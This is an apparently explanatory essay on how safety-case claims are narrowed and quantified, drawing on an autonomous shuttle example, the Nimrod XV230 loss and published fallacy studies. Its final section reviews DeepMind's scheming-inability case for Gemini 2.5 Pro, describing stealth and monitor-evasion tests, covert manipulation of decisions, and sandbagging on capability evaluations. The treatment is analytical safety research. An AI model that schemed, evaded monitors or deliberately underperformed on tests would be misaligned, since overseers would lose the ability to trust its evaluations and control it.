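The calculations above use only the system's test record. A researcher who had revisited RAND's problem objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify.

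An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to evaluate a precise claim. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. Few assessors can honestly assign all those probabilities. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the system has no critical faults. The calculation then uses the set of probabilities that gives the least favourable result while still fitting those beliefs.

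Bloomfield and Rushby explain the method with two quantities. Let c be the confidence that the system has no critical faults, and f the chance that a faulty system fails on any one demand. A system without critical faults never fails critically, so:

P(failure on one demand) = (1 − c) × f

Suppose a regulator wants this to be below 1 in 1,000. If the regulator gives the developers no credit for their design work, c is zero and they have to show by testing that f is below 1 in 1,000. If c is 0.9, they only have to show that f is below 1 in 100, which takes about a tenth as many tests. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this version is simplified, partly because it treats beliefs about c and f as separate.

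For an aircraft, the important question is whether it will survive a very large number of flights, n:

P(no critical failure in n flights) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

As n grows, the first term, c, stays the same, while the second shrinks at a rate that depends on the unknown f. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo found the value of f that gives the worst prediction. After 1,000 flights without a critical failure, and with c at 0.9, that value is about one failure in 4,000 flights. A fault that rare would probably not have caused a failure in the first 1,000 flights, but it probably would in the next 10,000. Even in this worst case, the aircraft has about a 93% chance of completing those 10,000 flights safely. With no prior confidence, the chance would be about 9%.

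Regulators can then proceed in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "bootstrapping". The test flights justify a small fleet for a few months, and its safe operation justifies a larger one. If each stage has ten times as many flights as all earlier flying combined, five stages take the total from 1,000 test flights to about 160 million, close to the roughly 150 million that the Airbus A320 series had flown by 2019.

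However, a worst-case risk of 7% in the first 10,000 flights is still high. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut it to about 0.7%, so the result depends heavily on c, which must come from the safety case rather than from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that general methods of calculating confidence may struggle to reach even 0.9, and they expect people to make the final judgement after considering the whole case. An assessor given this calculation should therefore examine the reasons for c more closely than the test results.

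Researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares it with RAND's approach and finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that the required driving distance could become feasible if prior confidence is fairly high.

The method can also help when the environment named in a claim changes. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old environment provide as much evidence as about 120 in the new one. An assessor can do this calculation only if the claim specifies which environment it covers.

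*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may depend on one another and the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can reduce conservative confidence. This is because a mediocre system whose results come in streaks could also produce one.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If its log records one failure but not the type, enough later successes can restore the assessor's confidence. Recording the type may instead reduce confidence to zero permanently, if the assessor has set no minimum for how often a good monitor fails in that way. Without that minimum, a good monitor might almost never fail that way, so the failure would suggest that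 the monitor is bad. A less detailed log can therefore make the same system look safer, even in a calculation designed to be cautious.

### Adding doubt to the risk

A claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands might be wrong, so an assessor should not necessarily expect the system to fail that rarely. Bishop and colleagues show how to account for that possibility, in a paper prompted partly by the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s.

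Sizewell B has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware backup. The software was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the lower figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

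They worked out how confident such a person would have to be. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand is below y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the probability is y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With y = 0.0001 and x = 0.0009, this gives:

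0.0009 + 0.0001 − 0.00000009 = 0.00099991

To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert therefore needs 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. The remaining 0.09% doubt accounts for nine-tenths of the bound. Making the system ten times as reliable would lower the bound only to 0.00091, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.00055. With 99% confidence, which most people would consider high, the bound is about 1 in 100.

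The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, a possibility that a single success rules out. In another example, the expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.0005. The bound starts at about 0.0105, but falls to 0.00085 after ten failure-free demands and 0.00057 after fifty. However long the system works, the bound can't fall below 0.0005 unless the expert also believes that the system might have no faults. If the expert considers that 50% likely, the bound after 100 failure-free demands is about 0.00028.

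Usually a false claim does not mean that the system always fails. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a more general formula for the overall risk:

overall risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the shuttle's developers are 95% confident in an argument that it causes at most one injury per million km, and think the rate could be 20 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 20), or nearly two injuries per million km. A town council that had agreed to a rate of one would be accepting almost twice that, so the assessor should ask how much harm could result if the claim is false.

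### Following confidence through the argument

To use that formula, the assessor needs a figure for confidence in the argument. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts at every step, because both methods give very low figures for large cases and take little account of how the argument works. They keep multiplication for steps with a single subclaim, which include concretion and substitution:

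confidence in claim = k × confidence in subclaim × confidence in side-claim

The strength of the inference is k, which equals 1 if the step is fully deductive. Their example infers the absence of unreachable code from test coverage. Confidence is 0.8 in the subclaim and 0.9 in the side-claim, and k is 0.95, so confidence in the claim is 0.684. The rule assumes that confidence in the subclaim does not depend on the side-claim. If it does, the assessor has to estimate how likely the subclaim is when the side-claim is true.

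Suppose an assessor is 98% confident that the shuttle's controller brakes within 0.2 seconds, and 90% confident in the side-claims about its speed and brakes. The stopping distance follows from these by ordinary mechanics, so k is 1 and confidence in the distance is about 88%. Raising confidence in the side-claims to 99% would raise confidence in the distance to 97%, so the developers should test the brakes on wet leaves before doing more testing of the software.

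Steps with several subclaims need different calculations. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are independent and sufficient, overall confidence falls to about 90%.

### Can anyone trust these numbers?

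Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that they can give implausible results. They tested the methods mostly by altering the inventors' own examples. In one, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list, so the conclusion depends heavily on the list being complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In other examples, 19 strong subclaims outweighed one that was almost certainly false.

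Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using their method would never reach such a calculation, because they first check whether the argument is logically sound and would reject any case with a side-claim that is almost certainly false. Their rule also gives more reasonable results. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, it gives 89.9% confidence in safety when the list is almost certainly complete, and 0.009% when it is almost certainly not.

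This answer works well for concretion and substitution, where one weak side-claim lowers the whole result and there are no other subclaims to hide it. It is less complete for decomposition. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so they depend on someone noticing it beforehand. That is easy if confidence in the subclaim is 1%, but harder if it is 70% and the assessors have already accepted the subclaim as true.

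Graydon and Holloway also showed that results can depend on how developers divide a claim. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their weighted version of the formula is a better defence. It weights each subclaim by its share of the risk, so splitting a subclaim also splits its weight, and the result stays at 72.5%.

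Neither reply provides the validation that Graydon and Holloway wanted. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they object that the techniques' inventors usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on examples in their report, and they say the probabilities in one example were "plucked from the air". Until someone compares such figures with how systems perform, assessors can reasonably use them to find the weakest part of an argument, but not to decide whether a system is safe enough.

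An assessor can also use a confirmation measure, such as Good's weight of evidence, to work out how much the latest evidence supports a claim, which high confidence in the claim doesn't show. If the shuttle's rate is one injury per million km, it has a 5% chance of completing three million km without an injury. If the rate is a tenth of that, the chance is 74%, so an injury-free three million km favours the lower rate by about 15 to 1. An assessor couldn't do this calculation for "acceptably safe", because the phrase doesn't imply an injury rate.

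### When a precise claim is beside the point

None of these calculations shows whether the claim is about the right thing. Rushby's slides, *Logic and Epistemology*, give an example of software that was correct but still had critical faults. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was nearing the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines lost power because the tanks feeding them were almost empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the software gave control to whichever one it rated healthier. The computer in control could no longer send commands to the rest of the aircraft, but the backup system did not take over because the two computers had not both registered as failed. The claim that "the computer rated healthier is always in control" would have been exact, easy to test and true throughout the flight.

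## How do narrowed claims lose hazards?

The claim about the A340's fuel computers stayed true while two engines lost power, because it covered which computer was in control but left out whether that computer could send commands. Developers can lose hazards in a similar way whenever they make a claim more precise. The shuttle's developers claim that it "injures a person in a collision less than once per million km on route R, at up to 25 km/h, in daylight without ice, during the first 12 months". None of these events would clearly count against them:

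- The shuttle hits a pedestrian after dark.
- It slides on ice and hits a cyclist.
- It brakes hard and a standing passenger falls.
- It stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance.
- A car swerves to avoid it and hits someone else.

Developers who leave a hazard out of a narrowed claim have lost it only if nothing prevents the hazard, no other claim covers it and nobody has knowingly accepted it.

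### What the wording leaves out

The shuttle claim defines harm as injury in a collision, so it doesn't count a patient who dies because the shuttle delayed an ambulance. Such delays could be much more common than collision injuries. Suppose the shuttle stops unexpectedly for five minutes once every 500 km, or 73 times a year. If ten ambulances a day pass each point on the route at random times, each stop has about a 3.5% chance of blocking one, so the shuttle would block two or three a year. At the claim's limit, it would injure someone in a collision only about once in 27 years. The developers could also improve their result while making the delays worse, because a shuttle that stops more readily will hit fewer people but block more ambulances.

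To catch an omission like this, developers can list everyone the shuttle might affect, including people who never ride in it, and ask how each could be harmed. An ambulance driver would probably think at once of blocked streets, which an engineer who studies collisions might overlook.

A claim can also cover only one cause of a harm. If a car swerves round the shuttle and hits a cyclist, the cyclist suffers the kind of injury the claim is about, but the developers can say that the car caused it. A reviewer can find such gaps by starting from the injury and listing the ways the shuttle could make it more likely. The operator could also count every injury on the route, whoever caused it, before and after the service begins. That count would include crashes the shuttle provoked, although a rise from four injuries a year to five could easily be chance.

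Sometimes a claim's wording covers a cause of harm that its evidence doesn't address. If someone blinds the shuttle's sensors with a laser and it runs into a pedestrian, the injury counts against the claim. But test driving would reveal little about this danger if nobody attacked the shuttle during the tests. A consultant argues in NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation* that the claim "the system is safe in daylight urban conditions" is insufficient unless developers also show how the system withstands foreseeable threats there, such as jammed signals, misleading signs and people who deliberately obstruct vehicles.

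Developers may also exclude the hardest conditions. NCC Group warns that if they alone define where and when a vehicle will operate, they may choose whatever suits their business. They also have a reason to play down the limits when they advertise the vehicle and to stress them after an accident. NCC Group therefore wants regulators to help set the boundaries, for example by requiring every vehicle to cope with the vulnerable road users it will commonly meet. Accident records provide another check. The shuttle claim excludes darkness and ice, so the council should know if half of the present injuries on route R happen in those conditions.

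Conditions that a claim excludes may still occur. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security test were less isolated than people had supposed. An assessor should ask what enforces each condition in a claim, and what the system does if that enforcement fails. A sensor that stops the shuttle from setting off in freezing weather would not help if ice formed while the shuttle was halfway along its route with passengers on board.

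The period can also be too short. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) imagine an electrician who claims that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that any of these might work today and fail soon. The electrician had taken "OK" to mean "OK now" without saying so. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the real fault is a missing concretion step, which should have defined how long the light had to last.

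The shuttle claim states its period, so a reader can see that it leaves out problems that appear after a year, such as corroded brakes or cloudy sensor covers. Renewing the approval every 12 months would not solve this by itself, because if the regulator looks only at the previous year's record, its evidence will always come from a younger vehicle than the one it is approving. The developers should also list the parts that change with age and the inspection that would detect each change.

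### When a convenient measure replaces safety

Another risk, according to NCC Group, is that when a regulator sets a broad goal and leaves developers to show that they meet it, "safe enough" tends to shrink to whatever is easiest to measure. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report how often a human had to take over, and some boast of thousands of miles between these "disengagements". NCC Group and the safety researcher Philip Koopman, whom it cites, consider the figure almost meaningless. It depends on how aggressively a company tests and which handovers it counts as safety-critical.

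The shuttle's developers could halve their figure by testing on quiet Sunday mornings. They could also tell attendants to wait longer before intervening, which would improve the figure but make the tests more dangerous. An assessor can check any measure for this weakness by asking whether the number could improve without the system becoming safer. The shuttle's collision rate has the same weakness, because the developers could lower it by making the shuttle stop more often in front of ambulances.

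NCC Group sells assurance services and owns Adelard, which developed CAE, so it would gain if regulators demanded detailed safety cases in place of simple scores. That is a reason to be cautious about its preferred remedy, especially since developers can also manipulate a long argument. But readers don't have to trust NCC Group to accept its criticism of disengagement figures, because anyone can see how a company could improve the figures without improving its cars.

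### Fallacies in published safety cases

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested whether faulty reasoning is common in real safety cases (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*). They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. Two members of the team read each one separately, noted the steps they considered fallacious, and agreed on a final list, which included fallacies from all three arguments.

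| Safety case | Subject | Fallacies found |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | Letting aircraft fly closer above one another in European airspace | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | Storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation for at least ten million years | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Managing European air traffic as a single system | 14 |

The whole-airspace case used evidence about parts of the system as evidence about the whole. It argued that "the airspace is safe" partly because each geographical area is safe. This argument left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in adjacent areas. Two aircraft could collide at a boundary even if every area followed its own rules perfectly.

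The shuttle operator could make the same mistake with its fleet. Suppose each shuttle stops safely whenever it loses its data connection. In a safety case about a single shuttle, that counts as a success. But if the fifty shuttles share one network and it fails, they will all stop at once and may block every street on the route. To catch this kind of omission, a reviewer has to ask which hazards arise only from interactions between the parts, or only when there are many of them.

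The Opalinus Clay case left out scenarios in a different way. An expert panel chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the argument did not list the ones the panel rejected. Greenwell and colleagues thought it should have listed some of them, with the panel's reasons. The case also assumed that anyone who disturbed the waste would have today's technology or something moderately better. That is a bold assumption to make about ten million years, although Greenwell and colleagues conceded that it is hard to avoid.

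In the vertical-separation case, four statements supported a claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one was relevant. The other three established that people had specified aspects of the training, which doesn't show that the training would work. A hurried reader could see four supporting statements and accept the broad claim based on a much narrower result. To prevent this, a reader can cover the top claim, read only the material beneath it, write down the strongest conclusion that material supports, and compare that conclusion with the claim.

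The study does not establish how common such faults are, because it covered only three cases, two of them preliminary. The reviewers also judged only the arguments, so a fallacy in the case for an airspace doesn't mean the airspace was dangerous.

The study shows more clearly that individual reviewers miss fallacies. In the vertical-separation case, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped recording a mistake that kept recurring. Even without the category containing that mistake, the two found 13 fallacies between them and none in common. A third reviewer would probably have found more. Hiring several is expensive, though, because the work takes costly expertise and reviewers still had to check safety arguments by hand ten years later, according to *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*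 (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016).

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel, probably from an overflow during mid-air refuelling, had reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, an extract from Haddon-Cave's review, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups, so the percentages cannot be added together. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable",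 and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that the Nimrod safety case nevertheless concluded that the aircraft was safe. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together. The engineers and other staff at the Nimrod's home base did not help prepare the case, and very few knew it existed.

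The fatal hazard was already on the list, so a longer list would not have prevented this mistake. The work could support, at most, a claim about the hazards that BAE Systems had closed, but the people who signed it off treated it as a case for the whole aircraft. If the top claim had been "the risks from 60% of the listed hazards are tolerable", any reader would have asked about the other 40%. Even that claim would have been too strong, since Haddon-Cave found errors throughout the analysis.

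Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Much of that flying took place before British Aerospace permanently fitted in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989, and before the RAF began using the aircraft heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those earlier flights were therefore evidence about the aircraft as it was before these changes to its equipment and use.

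A safety record can mislead even when nothing has changed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports the review's comparison with two 1980s disasters, the loss of the spacecraft Challenger and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The day before each, an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called the system safe.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would focus on managing risks and stop assuming safety. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two researchers at the University of York, that developers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where they still have work to do. The new wording helps only if the list of risks is good. Kelly has warned that the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated"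 may refer readers to a hazard log where the argument is much less straightforward. The claim also doesn't cover hazards that nobody identified.

### Keeping account of exclusions

To support the side-claim that a list of hazards is complete, singly and in combination, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest providing evidence that a competent team diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis.

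Combinations deserve attention because two hazards that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. On a dry road, the shuttle stops within 6.2 m. It needs 9.7 m if low sun delays its detection of a person by half a second, and 9.4 m if wet leaves weaken its braking. In either condition alone, it would stop before reaching a person who steps out 10 m ahead. With both, it needs 12.9 m and would hit them. A team with 40 listed hazards has 780 pairs to consider, so in practice it has to look for pairs in which both hazards affect the same margin, such as stopping distance.

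Reviewers can also raise defeaters against the concretion step, for example by objecting that the shuttle can cause harm by blocking ambulances, even without a collision. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed rules, this leaves the top claim unsupported but does not affect the lower part of the argument, so the claim about braking within 0.2 seconds would still appear as established. They acknowledge that a challenge to a concretion just below the top claim arguably calls everything beneath it into question, since the whole case may be establishing the wrong claim. They leave it to people to decide which parts to change, because no calculation can determine this. It makes sense to challenge the concretion steps before anyone spends months testing brakes.

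Once reviewers have found the exclusions, the developers need to record what happens to each one. They can cover the hazard in another case, enforce a limit that prevents it, or accept it as a residual risk. The shuttle's record might look like this:

| Excluded hazard | What the developers do | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after dark | Enforce a limit by blocking any trip that would end after sunset | What happens if a trip runs late? |
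| Collisions on ice | Enforce a limit with a temperature sensor, and send a driver if ice forms during a trip | How do passengers stay safe until the driver arrives? |
| Falls during hard braking | Cover them in a separate case for passenger safety | Is the combined injury rate still acceptable? |
| Blocked ambulances | Have a remote operator move the shuttle within a minute, and accept the remaining risk | Who accepted it, and did they consult the ambulance service? |
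| Crashes that the shuttle provokes | Accept the risk for a trial period, and count every injury on the route | How many extra injuries would end the trial? |

With the remote operator, the shuttle would block an ambulance about once every two years, for no more than a minute. The council still has to judge whether that is acceptable, but it can now do so knowing these figures.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual doubts into three levels. A significant doubt poses too much risk by itself, so the developers have to remove or reduce it. Minor doubts are tolerable individually but can add up, so ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold for concern even together. The developers therefore need to keep a running total. Thirty exclusions that each add 0.05 injuries per million km would together add 1.5, which is more than the limit in the shuttle claim.

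Accepted risks also need to stay visible. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, neither an accepted residual risk nor a refuted doubt affects the top claim. A council that reads only "the shuttle is acceptably safe" cannot tell whether the developers disproved the problem with ambulances or accepted it. The record should name the person who accepted each risk, and the summary for the council should include the larger risks.

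Each exclusion should also list events that would reopen it. For the shuttle, these might include a later timetable, a new ambulance station on the route, or a single trip in which it met ice. Naming them in advance means nobody has to decide under pressure whether they matter. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a duct carrying hot air ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". If the case had listed a ruptured duct as grounds for reopening the fire hazard, someone would have had to look at that hazard again.

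### Why the checks can fail

No one can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that when developers argue for safety from a list of hazards, they are really saying that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". Greenwell and colleagues count it as a fallacy, called arguing from ignorance, to conclude that no other hazards exist merely because nobody has evidence of any. It stops being a fallacy if the developers have searched thoroughly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search by the method's track record and the team's diligence, not by the number of hazards found, since a long list may contain mostly trivial ones.

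The people who narrow the claim often write the list of hazards too. If the shuttle's engineers think of safety as avoiding collisions, they will probably list only collisions and then find that the claim covers every item. An assessor would see an accepted method, a competent team and a perfect match between the list and the claim, but the ambulance would still be missing from the list. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind, in which people argued that a platform was safe without examining what might make it unsafe.

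Appointing an outsider only partly solves the problem, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. Haddon-Cave also cites a former railway inspector who complained to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The shuttle's developers would probably learn more from an afternoon with bus drivers and paramedics than from a second team of software engineers, because drivers and paramedics know things that software engineers don't.

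### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has advised developers to try to show that their system is unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and someone whose job is to finish a safety case has a strong motive to believe the system is safe.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a way to follow this advice, called eliminative argumentation, which they trace to Francis Bacon's 1620 account of scientific method. The reviewers start from the claim "the shuttle is not acceptably safe", list the reasons it might be true, and try to refute each one. The top claim of an ordinary safety case holds only if every subclaim is true, whereas a single true reason in a counter-case is enough to establish that the shuttle is unsafe. A reviewer who finds one strong reason therefore does not have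 to examine the rest of the argument.

The reviewers should try to refute the vague claim, because they can then use any harm they can think of. An obvious one is that the shuttle delays ambulances. If they instead try to show that the shuttle injures people in collisions more than once per million km, their review will leave out whatever the precise claim leaves out, and they may spend their time on brakes and sensors.

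A counter-case has the same logical gap as an ordinary one. If the list of reasons is incomplete, refuting every reason on it does not show that the shuttle is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues still prefer a positive argument as the main case, and treat contrary arguments as a guard against bias and complacency. That balance seems right, since a counter-case helps by changing what people look for. It would probably work best if the developers assigned it to people who had not written the precise claim and would lose nothing by refuting it.

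Narrow claims are still worth making despite these omissions, because they make gaps in the evidence easier to notice. If the shuttle's developers had claimed only that it was "acceptably safe", their evidence would still have covered only collisions. A paramedic who reads "injures a person in a collision" can ask what happens when the shuttle blocks the road, whereas "acceptably safe" gives them nothing to question. Readers of the Nimrod safety case accepted a broad claim of safety while the fatal hazard was still unresolved.

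The developers should still keep the vague claim at the top of the case, because an accident they never thought of can count against it. If a patient died behind a stationary shuttle, they could truthfully say that their precise claim still held, but they would find it much harder to insist that the shuttle was acceptably safe.

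## How well do frontier AI safety cases state their top claims?

The shuttle's developers could name a route, a top speed and an injury rate, so a paramedic could see what they had left out. Developers of frontier AI have more trouble writing a claim this specific. The reasons are visible in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming, because the company published its full argument and outsiders reviewed it step by step.

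### How outsiders reviewed DeepMind's case

DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skills to do serious damage, whatever its goals are. This is called an inability argument, and it does not try to show that the model has no hidden goals. DeepMind first argues that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind then reports that Gemini did poorly on tests of both, though if a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough.

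*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a review that used Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, also co-wrote the paper, so the review shows what the method can find but is not a neutral trial of it. DeepMind had little contact with the team. It clarified what it had meant by the top claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end.

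Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid being influenced by the others. Two reviewers then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's work. The whole team tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Nancy Leveson recommends.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's public summary of the model, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes for the case, from supporting a release to preventing regulation. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of the criticism is too harsh. But someone who finds the case cited in a model card could reasonably take it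 as a reason for the release.

### Faults in the top claim

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument is "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", followed by "even if it was misaligned".

DeepMind does not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, it says that a self-driving car crash is not severe, because fatal crashes already happen regularly with human drivers, and that the permanent destruction of humanity is severe. It leaves everything in between to society, so the reviewers wrote their own definition, drawing on a British government scale and New York's RAISE Act. They counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Read literally, this would exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people, though an appendix has the more sensible wording "greater than 100 fatalities".

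The threshold for severe harm affects a later step in the argument. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' own definition, and DeepMind's wording doesn't settle whether Knight Capital's loss is a counterexample.

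The placeholder "model X" is easy to replace with "Gemini 2.5 Pro", but a reader still would not know whether that includes the tools, memory and filters around the network. "Deployment Y" is harder to fill in because DeepMind describes the setting only as "internal deployment". If this means all of Google, it covers about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome, which each have billions of users. A model that edits code for a small research team could do far less damage than one that edits Android's code.

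The time limit is also informal. DeepMind expects its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months, but an immediate successor could be a slightly retrained version of Gemini or a much more capable model. In the model card, DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model stays below the level that triggers an alert, models the company develops before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level too.

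The claim is also broader than the argument supporting it. The paper's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, while the top claim in the diagram is that they "could not" cause severe harm, with no mention of scheming. Suppose a model misunderstands its goal and openly shuts down a payment system because it thinks this will help. The model is misaligned and may cause severe damage, but it has not schemed. The incident would refute the top claim, even though DeepMind's argument doesn't cover such incidents.

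The reviewers advise DeepMind either to narrow the claim to the mechanism and setting it has studied, or to add arguments that cover the other ways a misaligned model could cause harm. A narrower version, with invented details, might read:

"Until 30 September, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly cannot cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident by scheming, when DeepMind's research staff use it with the tools in list T and the oversight in document O."

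A reviewer could ask to see the list and the document, and object if an agent has access to a tool not on the list. DeepMind would still have to cover the payment system somewhere else.

The reviewers also call the words "even if it was misaligned" untestable. This seems slightly unfair, since the words are meant to make the claim hold whatever the model's goals are, so those goals don't need to be tested. But they do cause a problem with the evidence, because a misaligned model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. To accept the claim, readers have to believe that even a misaligned model would have done its best on the tests. DeepMind acknowledged this limitation but offered no argument to rule it out.

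### How far the tests supported the claim

The reviewers weighed the test results using the same principle as Good's weight of evidence. They gave their answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
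| Current models do not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| Current models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and hide the evidence, and in the other, it had to express prohibited content without an active monitor noticing. A model with real stealth should have done better on both. The reviewers found a third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, less informative because a model that was merely bad at planning would fail it too. They counted the other two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35–56% of the time without detection.

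DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Treating all eleven as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. If each distinct test favoured the claim by 1.5 to 1, eleven would favour it by about 86 to 1, but three by only 3.4 to 1.

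Most of these tests also lasted a single session and examined the model without the software it would be deployed with. In deployment, an employee might paste a description of the company's network into a prompt, or the system might save information from one session and use it in a later one. Gemini could therefore fail every test and still gain the relevant knowledge in use. To support the broad claim, DeepMind would have to test the whole system under realistic conditions, because more tests of the model alone would mainly strengthen the narrow claim.

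### DeepMind's reasons for the broad wording

According to the reviewers, DeepMind worded the claim broadly on purpose. It assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming. On that assumption, the claim doesn't need to mention scheming, because overseers would catch a model that openly shut down a payment system.

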